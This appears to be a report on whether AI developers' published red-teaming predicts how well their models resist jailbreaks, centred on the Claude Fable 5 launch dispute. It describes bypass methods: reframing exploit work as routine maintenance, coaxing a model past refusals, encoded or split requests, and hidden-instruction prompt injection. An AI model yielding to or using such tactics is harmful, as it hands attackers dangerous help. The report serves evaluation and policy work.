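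A direct test can be far more informative than the existence of a red-team programme. If 90% of resistant systems and 20% of weak ones pass the test, a pass raises the probability that a system is resistant from 50% to 82%, and a failure lowers it to 11%.

In this example, the absence of a programme is fairly strong evidence that a system is weak against attack. But outsiders can seldom use this evidence, because more than nine in ten systems come from developers that have a programme.

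### When nearly everyone has a programme

If 90% of weak systems came from developers with red-team programmes, the likelihood ratio could be at most 1.11, even if every resistant system did too. Learning that a developer had a programme could then raise an outsider's probability that its system is resistant from 50% to at most 53%. If only 30% of weak systems came from such developers, the ratio could reach about 3.3 and the probability 77%. Having a programme therefore becomes weaker evidence of resistance as more developers of weak systems adopt the practice, even if everyone else's programmes are as good as before.

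Something similar happened with system cards. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without one, although such cards were standard in the industry (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). An outsider could then tell xAI from its main competitors by checking whether a card existed, but a missing card didn't prove that xAI had done no testing. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about a month after Nolan's article, and from then on the check no longer distinguished the companies.

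Mentions of red-teaming have spread in the same way. In a safety framework dated 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) says it refers to industry best practices, such as red-teaming protocols. Any company can say this, regardless of how well its products resist attack.

### What four developers had published

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four models is a small check on real products. All four developers had said something about attacking their own safeguards, but some gave far more detail than others.

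Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5 from two bounty programmes and outside specialists. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, days before FAR.AI attacked the model. OpenAI described its own automated search and more than a month of testing by four private organisations, which had access from 3 June. It also disclosed AISI's universal cyber jailbreaks.

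Google DeepMind's February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier report for details of its safeguards. That report says that internal and external red teams continually test the safeguards against universal jailbreaks, but it gives no success rates, hours spent or examples. The red-teaming results it does describe come from experts who tried to extract information that would help an attacker more than the open web does. They concluded that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal help of this kind. This finding is relevant to how much harm a jailbreak could do, but not to how hard it is to find one.

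xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, published figures but described no outside attackers. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, jailbreaks placed in the user's message produced forbidden answers 1% to 2% of the time, and jailbreaks placed in the system's standing instructions produced almost none. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) carries the date 14 July, which falls within the week when FAR.AI tested that model. Nobody could have used it to predict the result beforehand.

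| Model | What the developer had published about attacks on its safeguards | Universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found (random search, expert-guided) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Two bounties with the number of attempts or submissions, a 20-hour outside attack, two narrow jailbreaks | 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated search, four private testers, AISI's successful jailbreaks, a retest after fixes | 0, 0 |
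| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A statement that internal and external teams test for universal jailbreaks, without results | 18, 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | Success rates of 0% to 2% for an earlier model, from the company's own tests | 63, 385 |

Because all four developers had described some red-teaming, knowing that a programme existed would not have helped anyone predict which models FAR.AI would break.

A low reported success rate for attacks would not have predicted resistance either. In its later card for Grok 4.5, xAI reports that the model complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests under a "broad, continuously updated set of jailbreak attacks". Yet 385 of FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided attacks each succeeded on at least three-quarters of the requests in one or more of five domains. Even if those 385 attacks had all failed completely in the other four domains, the average success rate across the 500 attacks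 would have been at least 11%, more than 15 times xAI's figure.

Both companies may have measured correctly. xAI's requests covered different subjects, and its attacks may have been weaker. An average over many attacks can also hide a few that work nearly every time. If one jailbreak in 140 always worked and the others never did, the average success rate would be about 0.7%, but an attacker who found that jailbreak would get an answer to every request. xAI doesn't list its attacks or say how many it used, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

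Gemini 3.1 Pro was harder to break than Grok 4.5, although Google had published no jailbreak figures. So the number of figures published didn't predict which of the two models was more resistant to attack.

### What four cases can show

The two developers that published details of attacks by outsiders, including some that had succeeded, were also the two whose models FAR.AI couldn't break. This suggests a link, but the match could easily be luck. Two developers picked at random from the four would be the two with the resistant models one time in six.

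Anyone who groups the developers after seeing the results may choose the features that fit. An assessment made beforehand avoids that problem. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about earlier models from the same four companies, says OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust. It calls xAI's claims dubious and notes that Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. The developers fall into the same two groups in FAR.AI's results, which came a model generation or more later. This makes hindsight a less likely explanation for the grouping, though the post is still one informal assessment of four companies.

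FAR.AI also tested earlier models from three of the developers and found the same pattern. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but many in Grok 4.3. These results don't add three independent cases to the original four, because a company's successive models share staff, methods and often safeguards.

A better test would be to compare developers' scores in an index of safety practices with their models' measured resistance. But few companies build leading models, so the sample would still be small. With ten developers, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. An index that also graded matters such as whistleblower policies might miss a real link between safeguard testing and resistance.

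Resistance to attack can also vary by domain, which the overall pattern does not show. xAI says it has filters aimed at both biological and chemical weapons, and it describes them in the same way. In its test of Grok 4.5, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in chemistry but none in biology. A reader could not have predicted this difference from xAI's description.

The grouping may not last. On 1 September, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) announced results from an outside company, LatchBio, which ranked the newer Grok 4.6 first among the models it tested for refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing routine work. This is consistent with Grok 4.5's good result in biology. However, a developer is more likely to publicise a first place than a last one, and the announcement does not show how Grok 4.6 would do in the domains where Grok 4.5 was weak.

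### Why detailed disclosure and resistance might go together

If the pattern is real, one of several possible explanations is that good programmes make products more resistant. This happened within one company when OpenAI fixed particular jailbreaks before launching GPT-5.6.

Another explanation is that a company willing to spend heavily on safeguards also spends heavily on testing them. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results in their comparison to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a multilayered system with ChatGPT Agent that July. If this explanation is right, a company that copied their red-teaming but not their filters would mostly find more problems without solving them. AISI's finding that resistance has little to do with a model's general capability also fits, since it suggests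 that companies have to invest in resistance separately.

The companies may have spent different amounts because they rated the danger of their own models differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic thought Mythos 5, the related model with fewer restrictions, could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any of its critical capability levels, although it kept safeguards as a precaution. xAI described Grok 4.5's knowledge of biology and chemistry as below its threshold for concern. Grouping the companies by how dangerous they judged their models to be fits FAR.AI's results as well as grouping them by disclosure does, and four cases are too few to show which matters more.

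The third explanation is selective disclosure. A company with weak safeguards may do just as much testing as one with strong safeguards but not publish it, because the results are unfavourable. Google says it does extensive red-teaming, and the table doesn't contradict this, because it records only what companies published.

These explanations are probably all partly true. Testing and building filters are hard to separate, since Anthropic used jailbreaks from one generation of classifiers to design the next. Comparing a company before and after it expands its testing would be more informative than comparing it with competitors, provided its filters stayed the same.

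A customer who only wants to predict which product is harder to break may not care which explanation is right, because if detailed disclosure and resistance usually go together, disclosure is useful evidence either way. A regulator has more reason to care. Suppose resistance comes mainly from spending on filters, and the law requires every developer to run a red-team programme and publish a description. Developers of weak systems would then publish the same documents as everyone else, and the documents would no longer help predict which systems resist attack.

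### Which details are hard to imitate?

A published detail is informative if it would be harder or more expensive for developers of weak systems to produce than for developers of resistant ones. Economists call such a detail a costly signal. General statements don't qualify. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) says that "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" helped to improve Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice model. That is probably true, but the developer of a weak system could say the same thing just as easily.

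Published failures are more useful, mainly because they make a company's favourable results more credible. In the invented example used earlier, 90% of resistant systems and 20% of weak ones pass the test. If a developer always publishes its result, a published pass raises the probability of resistance from 50% to 82%. But if half of all developers kept running tests until they had a favourable result to publish, 95% of resistant systems and 60% of weak ones would have a published pass. For an outsider who couldn't tell these developers from the others, a published pass would then raise the probability to only 61%. Evidence that a company also publishes its bad results moves the figure back towards 82%.

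OpenAI's disclosure of AISI's jailbreaks is evidence of this kind, as is its admission that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the surrounding filters, refused the most severe biology requests slightly less often than GPT-5.5. Neither result makes the product look stronger, so a company hiding bad news would have had good reason to leave them out.

A developer can disclose some failures and still have weak safeguards. In its Grok 4.20 card, xAI reported that the model complied with 30% of harmful requests on AgentHarm, a test for AI agents, and that prompt injection succeeded 33% of the time on another test. xAI deserves credit for publishing these unflattering figures, but they concern agents, whereas the card's reassuring figures concern jailbreaks in chat. A published failure best supports a favourable claim when both come from tests of the same safeguard.

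A retest after a fix can show that the programme led to repairs. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and applied it to CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve reproducing known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. This positive control showed that the jailbreak hadn't made the model incapable of the tasks. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks with the original safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

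A retest showing that the reported attacks no longer work is much harder to fake than a company's statement that it fixed all reported problems. But engineers who know exactly which attack the retest will use can block it without fixing the underlying weakness, so similar attacks may still work. A retest in which the original testers try new attacks would be better evidence.

The power to delay a release is potentially the most expensive signal, because a late product loses sales. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions an unnamed leading lab that held back a model until stronger biological and cyber safeguards were ready. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in phases, citing uncertainty about the model's new capabilities as a reason.

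But a delay can have other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, and a company may prefer to call any delay a safety measure. The evidence is more convincing if the company set a pass mark in advance and said what would happen if the model missed it. Google DeepMind does part of this for child safety, reporting that Gemini 3.1 Pro met launch thresholds set by specialist teams. It reports no such threshold for jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell whether any red-team finding about them could have stopped the launch.

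### Undercover tests at American airports

The US Transportation Security Administration runs a large airport screening programme with trained staff, scanners and pat-downs, but it did badly when attacked directly. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that government red teams posing as passengers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Fortune (2015) described one test in which a tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

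The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, and such testing was already routine. In Senate testimony, the inspector general, John Roth, counted eight audits involving covert tests between 2004 and mid-2016, including the checkpoint tests of summer 2015 (Roth 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). So the TSA had regular, independent attackers as well as an expensive screening operation, but an outsider could not have predicted from either fact that nearly every test would end in failure.

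Finding weaknesses in the TSA's checkpoints was not enough to remove them. An agent had already got past the checkpoints in 2013, according to the Washington Examiner's *TSA missed 95 percent of weapons, explosives in security tests*. After the 2015 results, the department's head ordered a series of fixes, which the TSA did not identify. *Watchdog slams TSA* (Kasperowicz, 2015) reports that Roth then told Congress that another round of tests in September had produced "disappointing and troubling" results. When AI developers publish red-team findings without a retest, readers have the same reason to doubt that the repairs worked.

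Screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests, so their true failure rate was probably between 88% and 99% if the tests were independent and typical of such attempts. But officials wouldn't say when the tests took place, and the result became public through people briefed on a report the department was still writing. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* says government officials later confirmed the result to CNN. The public therefore had no description of how the testers chose airports or hid the items. Professional testers who set out to beat the checkpoints may also succeed more often than most criminals would.

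The tests also did not measure how many people the screening deters, or how well other defences, such as watch lists and locked cockpit doors, protect a flight. An agency that relied on those defences could reasonably object to an assessment of aviation security based on the checkpoint figure alone.

### What outside tests leave out

AI developers can make the same objection, which is a good reason to take detailed evidence about their programmes seriously. FAR.AI didn't test how quickly a developer would notice a persistent attacker, or what the developer would do next.

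Much of a developer's protection may happen at that stage. OpenAI describes automated systems that look for dangerous patterns across many conversations, including patterns that no single message would reveal. Accounts that reach a risk threshold can face further automated review, and sometimes review by staff, who may restrict or ban them. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API can label their own users, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the others.

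Bans could make a jailbreak much more expensive to find. If a search needs 875 attempts and each carries a 1% chance of a ban, the attacker would lose about nine accounts on average. Replacing them could cost far more than the queries if every new account required a verified identity. Testers who are exempt from bans can't measure this obstacle, and a week-long test with fresh accounts may measure only part of it.

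How quickly a developer responds to new attacks also matters. Two products could have the same attack success rate in July even though one developer blocks a newly published jailbreak within a day and the other takes three months. OpenAI says it has a rapid response team and keeps running automated attacks after launch. A single outside test can't measure how fast that team works, but repeated tests could.

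Outside tests of a chatbot can't cover some threats. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without filters or monitoring. OpenAI lists access controls, intrusion detection and an insider-risk team among its defences against this. It also gives vetted security researchers and biologists more permissive versions of its models, so an attacker might try to impersonate one or take over an account. An outsider can't lawfully try to steal the weights and can test the vetting only with OpenAI's permission, so the company's own programme, or a tester it invites, has to cover both threats.

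For these defences, a description of the programme may be the only evidence available, but it can show that a programme exists without showing how good it is. OpenAI's system card reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous cases in its biology test set and 80.6% in its cyber one. Those sets included deliberately difficult and borderline examples, so the rates in ordinary use may differ. The system card doesn't report how many accounts the company bans, how long it takes to ban them or how many attackers return, so outsiders can't tell how well account enforcement works.

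Monitoring also can't fully make up for a failed direct test. A developer may ban an attacker an hour after the system gives a dangerous answer, but the attacker still has the answer.

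## What did the release of Claude Fable 5 show about red-team claims?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that extensive red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak. Three days later the US government restricted access to the model because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's claim could still be true, because the jailbreak that alarmed the government was not universal.

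Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, the system usually passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

### What Anthropic reported before the launch

ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The company added that outside red-teaming organisations had also found none. On 12 June it said that testing, including work by governments and its own staff, had totalled thousands of hours.

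According to Anthropic's system card, the public bounty used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and so did most of the private companies that Anthropic invited. A reader would probably assume that bounty hunters had spent those 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
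| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single requests, which sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
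| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with single harmful requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts. Many of these were probably quick variations, since the estimate works out to an average of 36 seconds each. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and Anthropic says both limits reduce its confidence in the result.

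AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. They couldn't reliably get it through a long task from start to finish, so they didn't have a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, which requires an attack to unblock most or all cyber tasks. AISI was still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned that its methods were new to this setting, so the time it took doesn't show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

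Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. It also wrote in the system card that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is a much more modest claim than a reader might infer from 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak.

### A bypass that Anthropic disputed

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he described using several AI agents to get answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. He published screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

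Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had instead persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models.

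That definition is narrower than the usual one. Anthropic lists refusal training as one of Fable 5's defences, so someone who talks the model out of refusing has defeated one of them, even if the classifiers still work. But Anthropic is right that this matters less if the answers are harmless.

A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers had trouble telling, because the system rerouted some of their test prompts to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could check its own records and said that a review of recent use had found no successful bypass that produced dangerous content, but outsiders couldn't verify this.

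### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the week of the launch and found a way to get cybersecurity help that the safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

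Amazon has said publicly only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, gives the fullest public description of the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked for her opinion.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to examine the code for security problems, but it cooperated when they presented the work as routine maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

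Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders do every day. Her account makes the result sound slightly milder than Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does, which says that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Such code can help a defender check a repair, but it can also give an attacker a starting point.

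### What the government said

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

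David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made most of the government's public case. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarises his post on X. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got through the barrier between Fable 5 and the cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined.

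An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, but a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the formal letter didn't explain the security concern either, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

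The parties also disagreed about what Anthropic had done wrong. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said openly that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and it says the government explicitly approved the release. If developers had to hold back any model they knew could be jailbroken, none could release a powerful one, because nobody knows how to make a powerful model that resists every jailbreak.

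The suspension is poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic, including an earlier dispute over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the report and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

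This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report did little harm, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have been used to do. If Haiku can demonstrate a flaw, that flaw can't be used to test whether someone using the technique could also reach the abilities that set Mythos apart. That test would require flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the comparison it describes covers only the tasks in the report.

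Anthropic also used a different standard in its own red-teaming than in its response to Amazon's report. For its red-teaming, it chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. It counted success on those tasks as a jailbreak even though weaker models could do them. After Amazon's report, it argued that a bypass was minor partly because weaker models could do the same work. Both standards are reasonable, but the first measures whether a safeguard fails and the second measures how much harm the failure does.

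On 30 June, Anthropic described every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, meaning that it unlocked only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding in the system card that it had got responses to offensive requests and sometimes several steps of malicious action. AISI didn't say in its summary how useful those responses were, so Anthropic may have had unpublished grounds for its description.

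### The new classifier and the model's return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure comes from retesting a known attack, so it shows only that this particular repair worked. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block it, but right that a fix would make the model worse, because Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

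Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But Anthropic doesn't say what CAISI tried, for how long or how often it succeeded. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, which confirms the decision but doesn't describe the evidence for it.

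If CAISI's view of the old safeguards is right, the government had restricted a product that its own testers thought had excellent defences. This is possible because a system can resist most attacks and still fail against a simple one that nobody has tried.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

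- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however broad or easy it is.

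That last rule would have determined the score in the Amazon case. The technique worked on more than one flaw and was probably easy to discover, so it would have scored on at least two criteria. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the capability gain is zero and so is the overall level. Officials who believed that Amazon had reached part of Mythos's abilities would have given it a higher score. Using the scale would have made it clear that the disagreement was about capability gain, but settling it would still have required an experiment with harder flaws.

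The draft also names no independent assessor to do the scoring, and a developer has a financial interest in a low score that keeps its product on sale. The rule against lowering a level gives little protection, because a developer that scores capability gain at zero has already set the minimum at zero. Amazon reported the jailbreak, which helps somewhat, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic.

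Even a score assigned honestly wouldn't measure how well a product resists attack. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the safeguard fails equally in both cases.

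The score can also depend on who finds the jailbreak. The same technique gets no points for discoverability if a trusted tester keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is posted online. This makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but somebody comparing two products should consider how each jailbreak was found and what it unlocked, as well as its level.

### What other testers found

0DIN, a company that pays for reports of jailbreaks and sells a tool for scanning AI systems, says 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Fable 5 on the first day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, compares this with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks 0DIN tried, what they unlocked or how it judged success, so the figure of 11 is an unverified vendor claim. Hall also attributes the government's action to Pliny's jailbreak,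 while the other accounts trace it to Amazon's.

The fall from 130 to 11 is consistent with stronger safeguards, but the catalogue consisted of jailbreaks that had beaten older models, so the fall probably exaggerates the improvement. 0DIN's claim doesn't contradict the result from the unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks without success. That partner tested only cyber requests, and Hall doesn't say which subjects the 11 jailbreaks covered.

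In Franco's study for the Italian institute AI4I, Fable 5 resisted attack better overall than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1. AI4I also tried fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, but these worked on Fable 5 in only 17 of 46,956 attempts.

Fable 5's resistance varied greatly by subject. In cybersecurity, adaptive search and persuasion succeeded 0.28% of the time, compared with 9.24% against Opus 4.8. On misinformation, they succeeded 21.7% of the time, and Fable 5 did worse than both other models. Anthropic designed Fable 5's extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, so we would expect roughly this pattern if the classifiers work.

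AI4I's results therefore support Anthropic's claim about cyber safeguards but not a general belief that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak. Software working without a human expert got 620 harmful answers from the model across all four kinds of attack. More than half of the successes in adaptive search came at the first step. Franco notes that the study didn't model every protection a product has in real use, such as monitoring.

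The software tailored its attacks to individual requests, so these 620 answers don't disprove the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 that summer and found none.

### Which claims survived

Before the launch, Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak. Neither Pliny's screenshots nor Amazon's report contradicts that claim as worded, and on 30 June Anthropic said that it still knew of none. However, the claim was based on less testing of Fable 5 itself than one might infer from the hours, and AISI was still working on an attack that had already partly succeeded.

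Within three days of the launch, Amazon's researchers got forbidden cyber help from Fable 5 by presenting the request differently. This disproved the broader impression that only an expert with days to spare could do so. Their success is weak evidence that Fable 5 is easier to break than its competitors, because narrow jailbreaks exist for every model. It does show that testers can spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak even when there is a simple way around one of the safeguards.

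Anthropic could in principle have found this weakness before the launch, but most of its red-teamers worked from a list of plainly offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a system. Amazon's researchers tested the boundary between attack and ordinary repair work, where requests were hardest for the classifiers to categorize. Once a product is public, people try tasks that its developer didn't think to assign.

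Publicity also revealed that Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model, a question that more hours of red-teaming couldn't have settled. They therefore had to argue about it in a single afternoon.

AISI's early success was the clearest warning in the system card that the safeguards could fail quickly. Anthropic did not give AISI access to the next version before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

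## What can outsiders ask for so that a developer's red-teaming counts as evidence?

Anthropic decides who may test its models before release, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could attack Fable 5 early but not the next version. Most outsiders also depend on a developer's cooperation. A large customer can write requests into a contract, an auditor can read confidential records, and some regulators can demand documents by law. All of them learn most from material that a developer with weak safeguards would struggle to supply.

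### Six requests

| Request | What the answer supports | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model, and the exact version, settings and safeguards tested | Whether the result applies to this product and these attackers | How good the testers were |
| The testers' skill, access, time, pay and exemption from bans | How much weight a failed attack deserves | Whether other attackers know better methods |
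| Every campaign and attempt, not only the successes | A success rate, or an upper limit on it | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Retests after fixes, including new attacks by the original testers | That the findings led to repairs | How long the repairs will last |
| Pass marks, and the consequences of missing them, fixed before testing | That a bad result could have changed the release | Whether the pass mark was strict enough |
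| The testers' right to publish | That no veto is hiding a bad result | What the developer kept from the testers |

A buyer should start from its own threat model, because a test built around a different one may be irrelevant. In its survey of red-teaming tools, CSET describes an office assistant that can read and send email, and a chatbot with some legal knowledge. The danger with the assistant is an attacker who hides instructions to steal company data. The chatbot can do harm without an attacker, if an ordinary user acts on false legal advice. A company buying the assistant should ask how often hidden instructions succeeded in the developer's tests.

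The number of campaigns matters because a developer can choose which ones to publish, and readers can't tell from the published reports how many others it ran. Suppose testers fail against 90% of resistant systems and 30% of weak ones, and a developer publishes reports of two campaigns in which the testers failed. If it ran only those two, the result is nine times as likely for a resistant system as for a weak one, and the probability that the system is resistant rises from 50% to 90%. If it ran five and published two in which the testers failed, almost every resistant system and 47% of weak ones would have given it at least two such campaigns to publish. The result is then only about twice as likely for a resistant system, and the probability rises to 68%.

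The fullest record of a test is the query log, which contains every prompt and response. Most red-team reports give summary figures instead, which CSET points out readers can't verify. AI judges often produce these figures. More than half of the 18 testing tools in the survey used such a judge, and their documentation didn't discuss how reliable the scores were.

An auditor who has the log can reread a random sample of the attempts that the judge scored as failures. Suppose a developer reports 10 successes in 10,000 attempts, and the auditor reads 300 of the supposed failures without finding a mistake. By the rule of three, the judge could have misjudged up to about 1% of the failures, or 100 missed successes. The auditor would have to read about 3,000 to lower that limit to 10. Reading the responses on which two judges disagree would find mistakes faster, but it wouldn't give a limit on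 the overall rate.

A developer can prove that it fixed a pass mark in advance by giving the mark to an auditor before testing starts, much as medical researchers register a trial before enrolling patients. The auditor can then see whether a bad result changed the product, the release date or the pass mark. A buyer could get the counts by attaching Kaur's reporting template to the contract, which could also require the developer to announce any change to the safeguards.

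### AISI's five steps

AISI suggested in 2025 how a developer could organise this kind of material, in a paper called *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The AI Security Institute also published a template of questions for developers to answer. The process has five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, and against whom. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
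2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use, though it may keep commercially sensitive details from some readers.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, such as red-team results for the whole system or its parts, fixed tests and automated attacks. Third parties collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer collected.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because attackers will develop new jailbreaks.
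5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes a justification. AISI sees value in letting outsiders criticise this document and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

Reassessment can catch faults that no test before release would find. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. The gap affected the company's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone relying on an older test of those classifiers could have been wrong about the product for most of a year.

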